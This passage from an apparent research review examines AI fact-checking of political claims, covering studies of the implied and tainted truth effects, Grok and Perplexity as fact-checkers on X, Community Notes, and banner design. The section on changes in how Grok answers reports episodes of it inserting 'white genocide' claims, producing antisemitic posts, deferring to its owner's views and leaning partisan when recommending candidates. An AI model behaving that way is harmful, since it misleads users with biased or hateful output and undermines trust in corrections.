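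Political bias can also go unnoticed when a developer publishes only the software's overall error rate. Suppose each candidate makes 30 claims, of which 10 are false, and the software wrongly flags 5% of one candidate's true claims and 25% of the other's. The first candidate gets one wrong flag and the second gets five, for the same total of six wrong flags as before. If the software also correctly flags nine of each candidate's false claims, viewers see 10 flags against the first candidate and 14 against the second, although both made the same number of false claims.

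People don't seem to allow for how often a warning will be wrong. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured how much people would pay for warnings of varying reliability. When the danger was unlikely, people did not lower their offers enough to account for false alarms. The most likely explanation, according to the study, is that they did not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. The experiment was not about politics, but a viewer who made the same mistake would trust a fact-checker's flags too much during a mostly truthful debate.

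### Wrong verdicts on real speeches

The six wrong flags in the example could lower belief in accurate claims (the tainted truth effect). Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested this with an authentic video of a political speech about the European Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme. Participants in the Netherlands saw the video, and some also saw an invented fact-check saying either that the speech contained false information or that the video was a deepfake (fabricated with AI).

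Both false fact-checks, one calling the real video a deepfake and the other making a milder accusation, made people find the video less credible, and the effect lasted for the three days of the study. A false fact-check that arrived three days after the video also made it seem less credible. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, so audiences may be more likely to question an extreme verdict. Neither accusation changed support for the policies in the speech, just as accurate fact-checks of politicians often correct beliefs without changing votes.

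This study is closer to a televised speech than the studies of headlines are, though the fact-check appeared after the video, not over it. It also suggests that if people believe anything that looks like a fact-check, a dishonest campaign could mislead them by publishing its own false "live fact-check" of an opponent.

### Claims without a flag

In the 60-claim example, the software also misses two false claims, which viewers may believe more because of the implied truth effect. Viewers still have reason to assume that an unflagged claim is true, since 34 of the 36 unflagged claims are true (94%), compared with 67% of all claims in the debate.

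Viewers can be misled when they overestimate how much the software has checked. If a debate contains 60 claims, 20 of them false, and the software flags only two of the false ones and none of the true ones, 40 of the 58 unflagged claims are true. That is 69%, compared with 67% of all the claims, so viewers learn almost nothing from the lack of a flag. But they can't easily tell this debate from one in which the software caught more of the false claims.

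Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) derived the same result in *The Implied Truth Effect* from Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. They then tested it on 5,271 people, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised that of untagged headlines, both true and false, by 0.011.

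Both effects are small, but a live service may leave many more false claims unflagged than flagged. If the effects stayed the same size, tagging fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would raise average belief in false headlines. But the effects might change, because people who saw very few tags might realise that nobody had checked most of the headlines.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a clearer warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Without any stamps, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. With the stamps, this fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones. Another group saw both these stamps and "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. This slightly reversed the implied truth effect, presumably because people realised that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

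A system that reuses human fact-checks would struggle to copy this solution. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rated a claim true or mostly true. Software that writes its own verdicts could confirm far more claims, but some of them would be false. In He and colleagues' studies, labelling a false headline as true raised trust in it by 0.27 to 0.45 points, so this mistake is probably worse than giving no verdict.

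### Doubting true claims in general

Fact-checks might also make people suspicious of accurate statements that nobody has flagged, as they did in the Slovak experiments. This would worsen an existing tendency to be too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

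Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, looked for this effect among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts in an imitation of Facebook and then rated several true and false claims. Some groups saw fact-checks that emphasised either the politician who had made a false claim or the claim itself. Other groups saw media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation.

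In the United States, the fact-checks that emphasised the politician lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and belief in true claims by 0.11. Those that emphasised the claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.37 points without significantly increasing doubt about true ones. In Poland, by contrast, doubt about true claims increased significantly only when the fact-checks emphasised the claim. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong. The results therefore give no clear reason to prefer either style.

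Both kinds of fact-check improved discernment among Americans, because belief in false claims fell by more than belief in true ones. But discernment gives true and false claims equal weight, and politicians may make many more true claims than false ones. In a debate with 20 false claims and 40 true ones, the American figures for fact-checks that emphasise the politician give an improvement of about 7 points on the false claims (20 × 0.35) and a loss of about 4 on the true ones (40 × 0.11). With six false claims and 54 true ones, the improvement is about 2 and the loss about 6. This calculation counts every mistaken belief as equally harmful, which is debatable, since believing one lie about election fraud may do more harm than doubting several accurate statistics.

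The harm may not last. A week later, Hoes and colleagues no longer detected either the increased doubt or the reduced belief in false claims among the Americans. PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* describes another experiment, in which misinformation and general warnings about it made factual news seem less credible, but fact-checks did not. General doubt therefore seems a smaller risk than a wrong verdict on a particular claim, where the evidence of harm is more consistent.

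### Whether people can spot the mistakes

Participants in the study by He and colleagues had a good opportunity to catch errors, since they could read the explanation, look at the sources and ask as many questions as they liked. Wrong verdicts still changed their trust.

Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found similar reliance on mistaken labels in three experiments with 1,313 people. They think people have learned from experience that warning labels are usually right, because humans have written most of them. Relying on labels is then sensible, but people carry the habit over to systems that make more mistakes. Horne and Nevo conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than labeling every falsehood.

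People might become more cautious after seeing an automated checker make several mistakes. But viewers have to notice the mistakes first, and using the checker may not make them better at spotting them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with AI about news items made people believe less misinformation but did not give them lasting skill in telling true news from false.

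Some viewers will know enough about a subject to recognise a wrong verdict. A nurse, for instance, may know that a candidate's figure for hospital waiting times is correct when the fact-checker has marked it false. Most people know little about most of the subjects in a debate, so they will usually learn about an error only if the service, a journalist or the candidate tells them.

### Retractions and later trust

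No published experiment appears to have tracked viewers' trust in an AI fact-checker after it admitted a mistake about a politician. The nearest evidence concerns a news organisation. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for ISIS. Participants later saw the CBC retract the story, another user question it, both, or neither.

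| What people saw | Belief accuracy (four-point scale) | Trust in the CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Another user's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then doubts | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Doubts, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the false story. Only 19% of people who saw the retraction alone still thought the claim was accurate, compared with 63% of those who saw neither the retraction nor another user's doubts. The retraction also slightly reduced trust in the CBC, even when it came before anyone else questioned the story. The doubts alone reduced trust less, but left most people believing the false story. Freitag and colleagues note that the other user only questioned the source, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, so who was speaking doesn't fully explain the difference in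 belief.

These results favour a prompt and prominent retraction when a fact-checker has made one error. Retractions are riskier for a service that makes six errors in an evening. If each retraction lowered trust by 0.11 points and the losses added up, trust would fall by 0.66 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The total loss might be smaller, since viewers could get used to retractions or even respect the service for making them. But they could also decide after a few retractions that the service is useless and ignore its correct verdicts too.

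A fact-checker can lose trust even when it is right. In two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but also made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The loss of trust was greatest when the fact-check corrected a false claim that suited the reader's politics. A service that corrects one candidate more often than another may therefore lose the trust of that candidate's supporters, even if its verdicts are fair.

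Mistakes would give those supporters a better reason to leave. A campaign has a strong incentive to publicise a wrong verdict against its own candidate, but no incentive to publicise one against the opponent. Each side would then hear mainly about the errors that hurt its own candidate, and both could conclude the software was biased against them.

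## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

Between February and September 2025, X users asked chatbots to fact-check other people's posts more than 1.5 million times in English alone. The chatbots replied publicly, usually within minutes, making this the largest real-world case of quick automated correction. Their answers made beliefs more accurate on average, but Democrats and Republicans tended to ask different chatbots and reacted differently to Grok, which Elon Musk owns.

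X added Grok to its threads on 7 March 2025. A user who doubts a post replies with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers in the thread, where anyone reading can see it. Elon Musk's company xAI builds Grok, and Musk also owns X. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Users asked it to verify something in about 18% of their messages and asked for other information in 37%. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply. By early 2026 the median reply to a fact-checking request took 59 seconds, according to *Fact-check?*, which is about as fast as Verum Signal's checks of press conferences. But users typically requested verification about six hours after the original post appeared, and the median reply had only 44 views.

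### Who asks, and whose posts they question

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts. They lowered the count to 1,555,275 in a September 2026 revision. The 7.6% share is well below the 18% that Bobek and colleagues found, probably because the two teams covered different languages and months and defined a request differently.

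Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity, according to Rand. Rand sees this as an early sign that AI is splitting along political lines as other media have, with "different political tribes, different AI referees". In the experiments with left- and right-leaning chatbots, most liberals and most conservatives also chose the one that shared their leaning. Grok's appeal to Republicans is unsurprising because, as He and colleagues point out, xAI has explicitly configured it to be "not woke".

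Republicans' posts were about twice as likely as Democrats' to attract a fact-check request, and users of both parties were more likely to ask about them. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, even though some Republicans had turned to Grok looking for more favorable fact-checks.

The choice of chatbot still affects what people read. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity checked, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements, such as one rating a post true and the other giving a mixed verdict. If Republicans and Democrats each relied on their preferred chatbot, they would get opposite answers on about one in seven of these posts.

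### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with those of the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can build into their own software did better than the Grok account on X, and Grok 4 agreed with the professionals as often as they agreed with each other, at 64%. A broadcaster would probably use one of these developer versions.

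The September 2026 version of the study used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank from 9.5 points in the earlier version to 1.4, but more than half of the change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other. The two versions of the study may also have tested different versions of Grok, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that Grok improved.

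These rates look low for both professionals and software, partly because a scale with middle categories leaves room for slight disagreements. In *Fact-check?*, a Perplexity model judged posts that Grok had clearly rated true or false. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two chatbots can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is right.

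### What the answers do to beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, because the records of requests don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Reading a chatbot's fact-check moved participants' beliefs towards its verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

Democrats and Republicans responded differently to an answer when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarized. A generic "AI" label made little difference in most labeling experiments, but this result suggests that a particular AI can acquire a partisan reputation. The obvious explanation is that Grok's owner, Musk, campaigned for Trump in 2024, while Perplexity has no comparably partisan owner.

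The split doesn't necessarily mean that Grok's answers backfired with Democrats. The experiment measured reactions to written answers about posts. A viewer who distrusts Grok might react more strongly if its name appeared on screen under a candidate during a debate.

### Community Notes and the cross-party vote

Users could already correct posts on X through Community Notes, which they write and rate. Columbia Journalism Review explains that a note appears under a post only if raters who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings.

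Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. The first is rated helpful by 76 of the left-leaning users but only 3 of the right-leaning ones, or 79% of all users. The second is rated helpful by 52 and 13, or 65% of each group. The first note would win a simple vote, but X's method favours the second because its support doesn't depend on politics. The software can block a note whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even after dozens of people have rated it, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

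This rule gives people on both sides a reason to trust the notes that appear, but it is slow and leaves most posts uncorrected. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours between a post and its first helpful note. *Fact-check?* compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026.

| | Grok's replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 59 seconds after the request | 21 hours after the post (2025 data) |
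| Coverage of the 29,294 posts | At least 24,439 answered | 968 with a visible note |
| Approval before publication | None | Raters who usually disagree |
| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |
| Position | A reply in the thread | Directly under the post |

Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. People therefore often doubt accurate posts, and Community Notes can't reassure them, because X displays only notes that mark a post as misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were accurate. Raters found these notes helpful more often than critical notes, but X showed none of them.

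Grok isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a visible note. Glauser reports that the chatbots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading. But *Fact-check?* found that 37% of the visible notes on posts Grok had rated true were about missing context, outdated information or a minor detail rather than the main claim. A chatbot that checks only the literal claim would miss these problems.

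### AI-written notes and the decline in human ones

X began accepting notes written by AI in September 2025. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who isn't already a contributor can build a note-writing bot, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that X can't see how these bots work. People still have to approve the automated corrections in the cross-party vote before readers see them. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the AI writers' share of all notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January.

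AI can also help people write better notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, had 893 people write notes on political posts and revise them after feedback from GPT-4. Feedback that argued against the note improved notes the most, as judged by Democrats and Republicans, although writers were less willing to use it. Telling writers that the feedback came from a human expert instead of AI did not significantly change how much of it they used.

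Meanwhile, fewer people were taking part in Community Notes. According to Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to predict what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the prediction. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, and any other changes on X in March 2025 could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it.

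Bobek and colleagues think Grok and Community Notes complement each other. In their data, posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note. Grok could still be displacing Community Notes, because volunteers who quit stop writing notes on all posts, including those that draw few questions to Grok. Comparing posts with each other wouldn't detect that loss, but Zhou and Hou's comparison over time could.

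If chatbots are replacing Community Notes, X is giving up corrections that both sides have approved for faster ones that nobody has approved. Community Notes was already missing most election falsehoods. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about misinformation on the 2024 presidential election never reached users. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

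### Why Republicans' posts attract more flags

Community Notes called 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic posts misleading, according to *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025), also by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. The data cover English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. The researchers found that Republicans did not post enough on X to explain the difference.

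Mosleh, quoted by Wolfson College, says the result shows a real difference in how often the parties share misinformation. Users with different views had to agree on the notes, and neither academics nor professional fact-checkers chose the posts or wrote the notes. Mosleh argues that this undercuts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's case for dropping fact-checkers, which was that the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans.

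Raters found 10% of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democratic posts. This is evidence against the suggestion, made in a Science 2.0 opinion piece, that Republicans get caught more often only because Democrats demand more notes. If Democrats had been writing large numbers of frivolous notes about Republicans, raters should have found a smaller share of the notes on Republican posts helpful.

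Those rates explain only part of the difference, since 10 is about 1.4 times 7. To produce the full 2.3-fold difference, contributors must also have proposed about 1.6 times as many notes on Republican posts (2.3 ÷ 1.43), assuming one helpful note per flagged post. The additional notes could reflect closer scrutiny, more misinformation or both. The gap in pass rates is also ambiguous, because one party's false claims may be easier to disprove than the other's.

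*Request a Note* (2025) examined 98,685 posts on which users had requested a note. Contrary to what the sceptical reading predicts, users requested notes on more posts by Democrats than by Republicans, while contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans. Contributors also favoured more misleading posts and passed over much of the political content that users had asked about. A Republican could still suspect bias in the contributors' choices, but couldn't attribute it to Democrats flooding the system with requests.

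Grok's ratings provide separate evidence, since its owner has no obvious reason to make it harder on Republicans. The Grok data are from 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and their claims probably drew more attention. But the Community Notes data are from Joe Biden's presidency, so extra attention to the president's party can't explain both results.

### Grok's errors

Many of Grok's documented failures occurred during breaking news, when there is little reliable information to search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. According to NewsGuard, Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X both confirmed a false story that China had flown military aid to Iran. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists mistakes about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia and American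 strikes on Iran. He advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story, though he thinks it may be right more often than wrong overall.

Some errors made people doubt authentic political images. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes how Grok wrongly identified photographs posted by Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, as old ones. Grok also wrongly dated MSNBC's 2025 footage of a "No Kings" protest against Trump to 2017, and American politicians spread the claim, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI*. People who already distrusted MSNBC took its accurate report as evidence of dishonesty, which is an example of the tainted truth effect in a real political dispute.

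Grok's answers sometimes improve after human fact-checkers publish their work. Full Fact asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its articles on them. After publication, Grok used Full Fact's article to correctly identify some images of Earth as AI-generated, but two Gemini models still got it wrong. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok missed some fakes and identified others by citing fact-checkers.

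### Changes in how Grok answers political questions

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, it produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

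*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces instructions that tell Grok 4 to "trust your own knowledge and values", even when search results are about Grok, and to reject any vulgar earlier output of its own that it finds on X. These instructions look like fixes made after the July episode.

Different versions of Grok can also give very different answers at the same time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked several models to score the credibility of an ethnonationalist claim. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75, or about 50 with reasoning mode on, while Grok 3 gave it 30 and an earlier Grok 4 gave it 24. Readers on X can't easily tell which settings produced an answer.

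In October 2026, a study with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked chatbots whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its recommendations seem to depend heavily on its searches and sources. The researchers also noticed that some requests contained extra instructions the user couldn't see.

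Recommending a candidate is a different task from checking a claim, and Grok rated Republicans' posts false more often than Democrats' in 2025. Its accuracy on election facts was not unusually low in 2026 either. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), Grok 4.3 was accurate 66% of the time on American election information, close to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at 64% but well behind Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. Still, a Democrat who hears about the 92% figure has an understandable reason to ignore Grok's fact-checks.

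No published study appears to have measured trust in Grok before and after one of these episodes. Tens of thousands of people a day were still asking it to check posts in March 2026, according to Mantzarlis. Demand remained high enough in October that X limited replies at busy times to paying subscribers. But people can use a free, convenient tool without trusting it much, and some ask Grok only to embarrass the person who wrote the post. *Fact-check?* classified 24% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question.

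### Corrections that viewers haven't asked for

On X, somebody asks for the check, whereas an on-screen correction appears whether or not the viewer wants it. People who ask sincerely already doubt the claim, but a supporter watching a candidate's speech may not. The survey experiment is a better guide to how such supporters would respond than the records of requests, because the researchers decided what participants saw.

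A post's author and others reading the thread don't ask for the correction either. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared corrections that people wrote themselves with those they made by tagging Grok, using 100 replies. Personal attacks followed 72% of the human corrections and none of those made through Grok. Software might therefore draw less hostility than a debate moderator who contradicts a candidate. But insulting a chatbot is rather pointless, so the lack of attacks doesn't mean that the people corrected accepted what Grok wrote.

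Users also choose which claims Grok checks by asking about them. Grok rated about half the posts in the *Fact-check?* sample as true. Most politicians' speeches probably contain a larger share of true claims, so a higher proportion of Grok's "false" verdicts on a speech would be mistakes.

X users can also choose which chatbot checks a claim, while everyone watching a broadcast sees the same corrections. A single checker would prevent Republicans and Democrats from getting opposite verdicts from different chatbots, but viewers who distrusted it could only ignore the corrections or change the channel.

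Grok would be fast enough for a debate, but on X it usually answers questions about posts that are already hours old, so journalists have had time to publish something it can find. The cross-party vote behind Community Notes would be little help with new claims during a 90-minute debate. A broadcaster could only show notes that had already won support from both sides, for claims that a candidate had made before.

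## Design choices compared across the experiments

A broadcaster that shows AI corrections during a speech has to decide how much to write, how firmly to word it, which sources to cite and which claims to cover. Researchers have tested most of these choices one at a time, usually on people reading a page at their own pace. Their results suggest relevant facts matter much more than style. The hardest choice is probably which claims to cover, because accurate checking looks one-sided whenever one candidate makes more false statements.

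### A verdict alone or with reasons

The best evidence that a correction needs facts comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, asked for their reasons and had GPT-4 argue against them. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones the effect on belief depended on. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average rating beforehand was about 82.

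| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 points |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI's answers are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

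Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. It is the closest any of these experiments comes to a bare verdict. The other versions may also differ a little from the standard one, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

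People who believe a conspiracy theory have usually thought about it for some time, while a debate viewer may have first heard a disputed crime figure ten seconds before the correction appears. A verdict without an explanation might be enough when the viewer has no stake in the claim. In Brashier and colleagues' headline experiments, one-word tags still improved accuracy a week later.

Reasons might also help viewers notice when the software is wrong, but the evidence is disappointing. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research.

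People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. They used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

However, every participant could also open the two documents behind each verdict. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence. A television viewer has neither the documents nor the five minutes that participants had for each claim. Linking to the evidence wouldn't help much, because Warren and colleagues cite studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on a link.

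Viewers also have to understand the verdict, and some readers misunderstand it even in a full article. In *Designing and Evaluating Presentation Strategies for Fact-Checked Content* (Hettiachchi, Ji and colleagues, 2023), 76 people read eight fact-checks and said whether the fact-checker had found each claim true or false. Adding a rating icon, a summary and subheadings raised the share of correct answers from 82.9% to 89.1%. Adding the organisation's accreditation, details about the author and a list of sources produced the same improvement.

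That improvement amounts to about 19 more correct answers out of 304. Because the researchers added three features at once, it is also unclear whether the icon helped. Other research on rating icons has had mixed results. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rating scale made corrections of non-political claims more effective, and a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which fact-checks with visual ratings had weaker effects than those without. The meta-analysis compared different studies, so the ratings may not have caused the difference.

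The safest design for a live screen is probably a plain verdict followed by one fact. For example, "False. The homicide rate in 2015 was half the 1991 rate." is 56 characters long, short enough even for FactPopUp's small box. A half-true verdict needs the fact most, because viewers can't tell from the verdict alone which half is true. In the New Jersey debate experiment, half-true banners had no more effect than showing no banner, though the groups were small.

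### How much detail and how much confidence

More detail makes an AI's answer more persuasive, but a very confident tone doesn't seem to. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI's answer to each and judged them again. The short answers contained one fact and one source, and the detailed ones had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Some answers hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some expressed certainty with words such as "undoubtedly", and the rest did neither.

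On a 100-point scale, detailed answers moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than short answers did. Detailed answers also raised the odds of people changing sides, for example from "true" to "false", to about 2.4 times the odds with short answers.

| Tone of the AI's answer | Average movement towards the AI's position | Judgments that moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
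| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Very confident | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

Compared with hedged answers, plain answers roughly doubled the odds that participants changed sides, while very confident answers did not raise the odds significantly. Participants misread the AI's position in 9.8% of cases, which explains some of the movement in the wrong direction. They had unlimited time to read the answer, so the rate would probably be higher during a debate.

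A banner should therefore state its verdict plainly, at least when the software is right. The AI's factual answers were always correct in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a plain tone also makes wrong answers more persuasive. Hedging may be worthwhile when the evidence is weak, because it would probably make wrong answers less persuasive too.

People respond to stated uncertainty. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50%, and 47% of the less certain ones. But a percentage is easy to misread. The model rated one claim about windmills "False" with 31% certainty, which a viewer might reasonably take to mean that the claim was probably true. A live service could avoid this problem by showing only verdicts above a fixed level of certainty, though viewers might then assume that claims without a verdict were true.

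Detail also takes time to read. He and colleagues allowed their chatbots up to 300 words per answer, with at least three sources. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read, five times as long as Squash kept its summaries on the screen. Even the shortened conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiment averaged 588 words. A broadcaster could put one fact on the screen and the rest on a web page, but most viewers would see only what was on the screen.

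### Which sources to cite

Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources to avoid biasing participants, who complained about the omission. Some looked for other signs of reliability and gave more credit to documents with statistics, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. A precise figure on a banner may also make a correction seem more credible, even if the figure is wrong, which is one reason to name its source.

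For political claims, the most persuasive source may be one on the speaker's own side. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict that cited sources from the participant's political side, the other side, or a third party. Citing a source on the participant's side did not make corrections more effective in general, but it did when the false story also suited that side.

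The study used two kinds of story and three kinds of source, so each group had about 114 people if the groups were equal. A simple comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, so the study may have missed smaller advantages for the other sources. But its main result agrees with the 2022 election experiment by Carey and colleagues, in which statements by Republican judges and officials made Republicans more likely to accept Biden's victory.

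Because every viewer sees the same banner, a broadcaster can match the source to the speaker but not to each viewer. For example, it could cite a Republican official when a Republican candidate gets election figures wrong. The people most inclined to believe the claim are then likely to trust the source. This is an inference from experiments on text, and a suitable source won't always exist.

The software should also decide the verdict before choosing which source to display. RealTiCheck's accuracy depended partly on which outlets it used, so searching for a friendly source first could produce a more persuasive banner with the wrong verdict.

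### Tone and format

Tone has made little difference in experiments with video. INMA's *Research* (2024), an article from a news industry association, describes a Center for Media Engagement test of two styles of television fact-check. The fact-checks covered the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, either for children or for people who were pregnant or trying to conceive. In the "just-the-facts" style, the newscaster presented the evidence, while in the "empathetic" style, they took viewers through the process of finding the truth. A control group watched a weather story.

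The researchers measured beliefs several weeks before the broadcast and again after it. The two styles corrected false beliefs equally well, and neither made the story seem more credible. Democrats rated both as more credible than Republicans did, so the gentler style doesn't seem to have overcome partisan distrust. INMA gives no sample size or effect sizes, which makes it hard to rule out a modest difference between the styles.

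Young, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Fact-Checking Effectiveness as a Function of Format and Tone*, compared a long written fact-check with a humorous video and a serious one among 525 participants. The videos worked better than the text, but the humorous one worked no better than the serious one. Young told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that video can hold attention and reduce confusion.

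The results of these experiments are a reason to broadcast a spoken summary of the main corrections after the debate, when it would not compete with a candidate for viewers' attention. They are a weaker reason to add sound or animation during the speech, because participants had nothing else to watch.

A "truth sandwich" states the truth, then the false claim, then the truth again. *Beyond Belief Correction* suggests that a classic fact-check may correct beliefs better, while the sandwich may help rebuild confidence in fact-checkers and encourage people to check claims later. Three statements are too many for a banner, but a presenter could use the format in a summary.

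Presenting the conversation as a debate did not noticeably reduce the effect of Costello and colleagues' AI, so viewers can probably tolerate open disagreement. Insults are riskier, because vitriolic arguments written by GPT-3 made people's political attitudes more extreme. A calm factual sentence avoids that risk and has shown no drawbacks in the experiments so far.

### One message or a conversation

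In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a single message had most of the effect of a full conversation, even though a conversation lets people raise objections. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after one message, and only 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Adjusted for starting beliefs, the single message's effect was about 79% of the conversation's, with a plausible range of 58% to slightly over 100%.

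This is encouraging for banners. The main reservation is that the AI wrote each message in reply to the reasons that participant had typed, whereas a broadcaster has to send everyone the same sentence. One viewer might believe a false claim about crime because of a statistic and another because of a burglary next door, and one fact may not answer both. The AI's messages were also longer than a banner.

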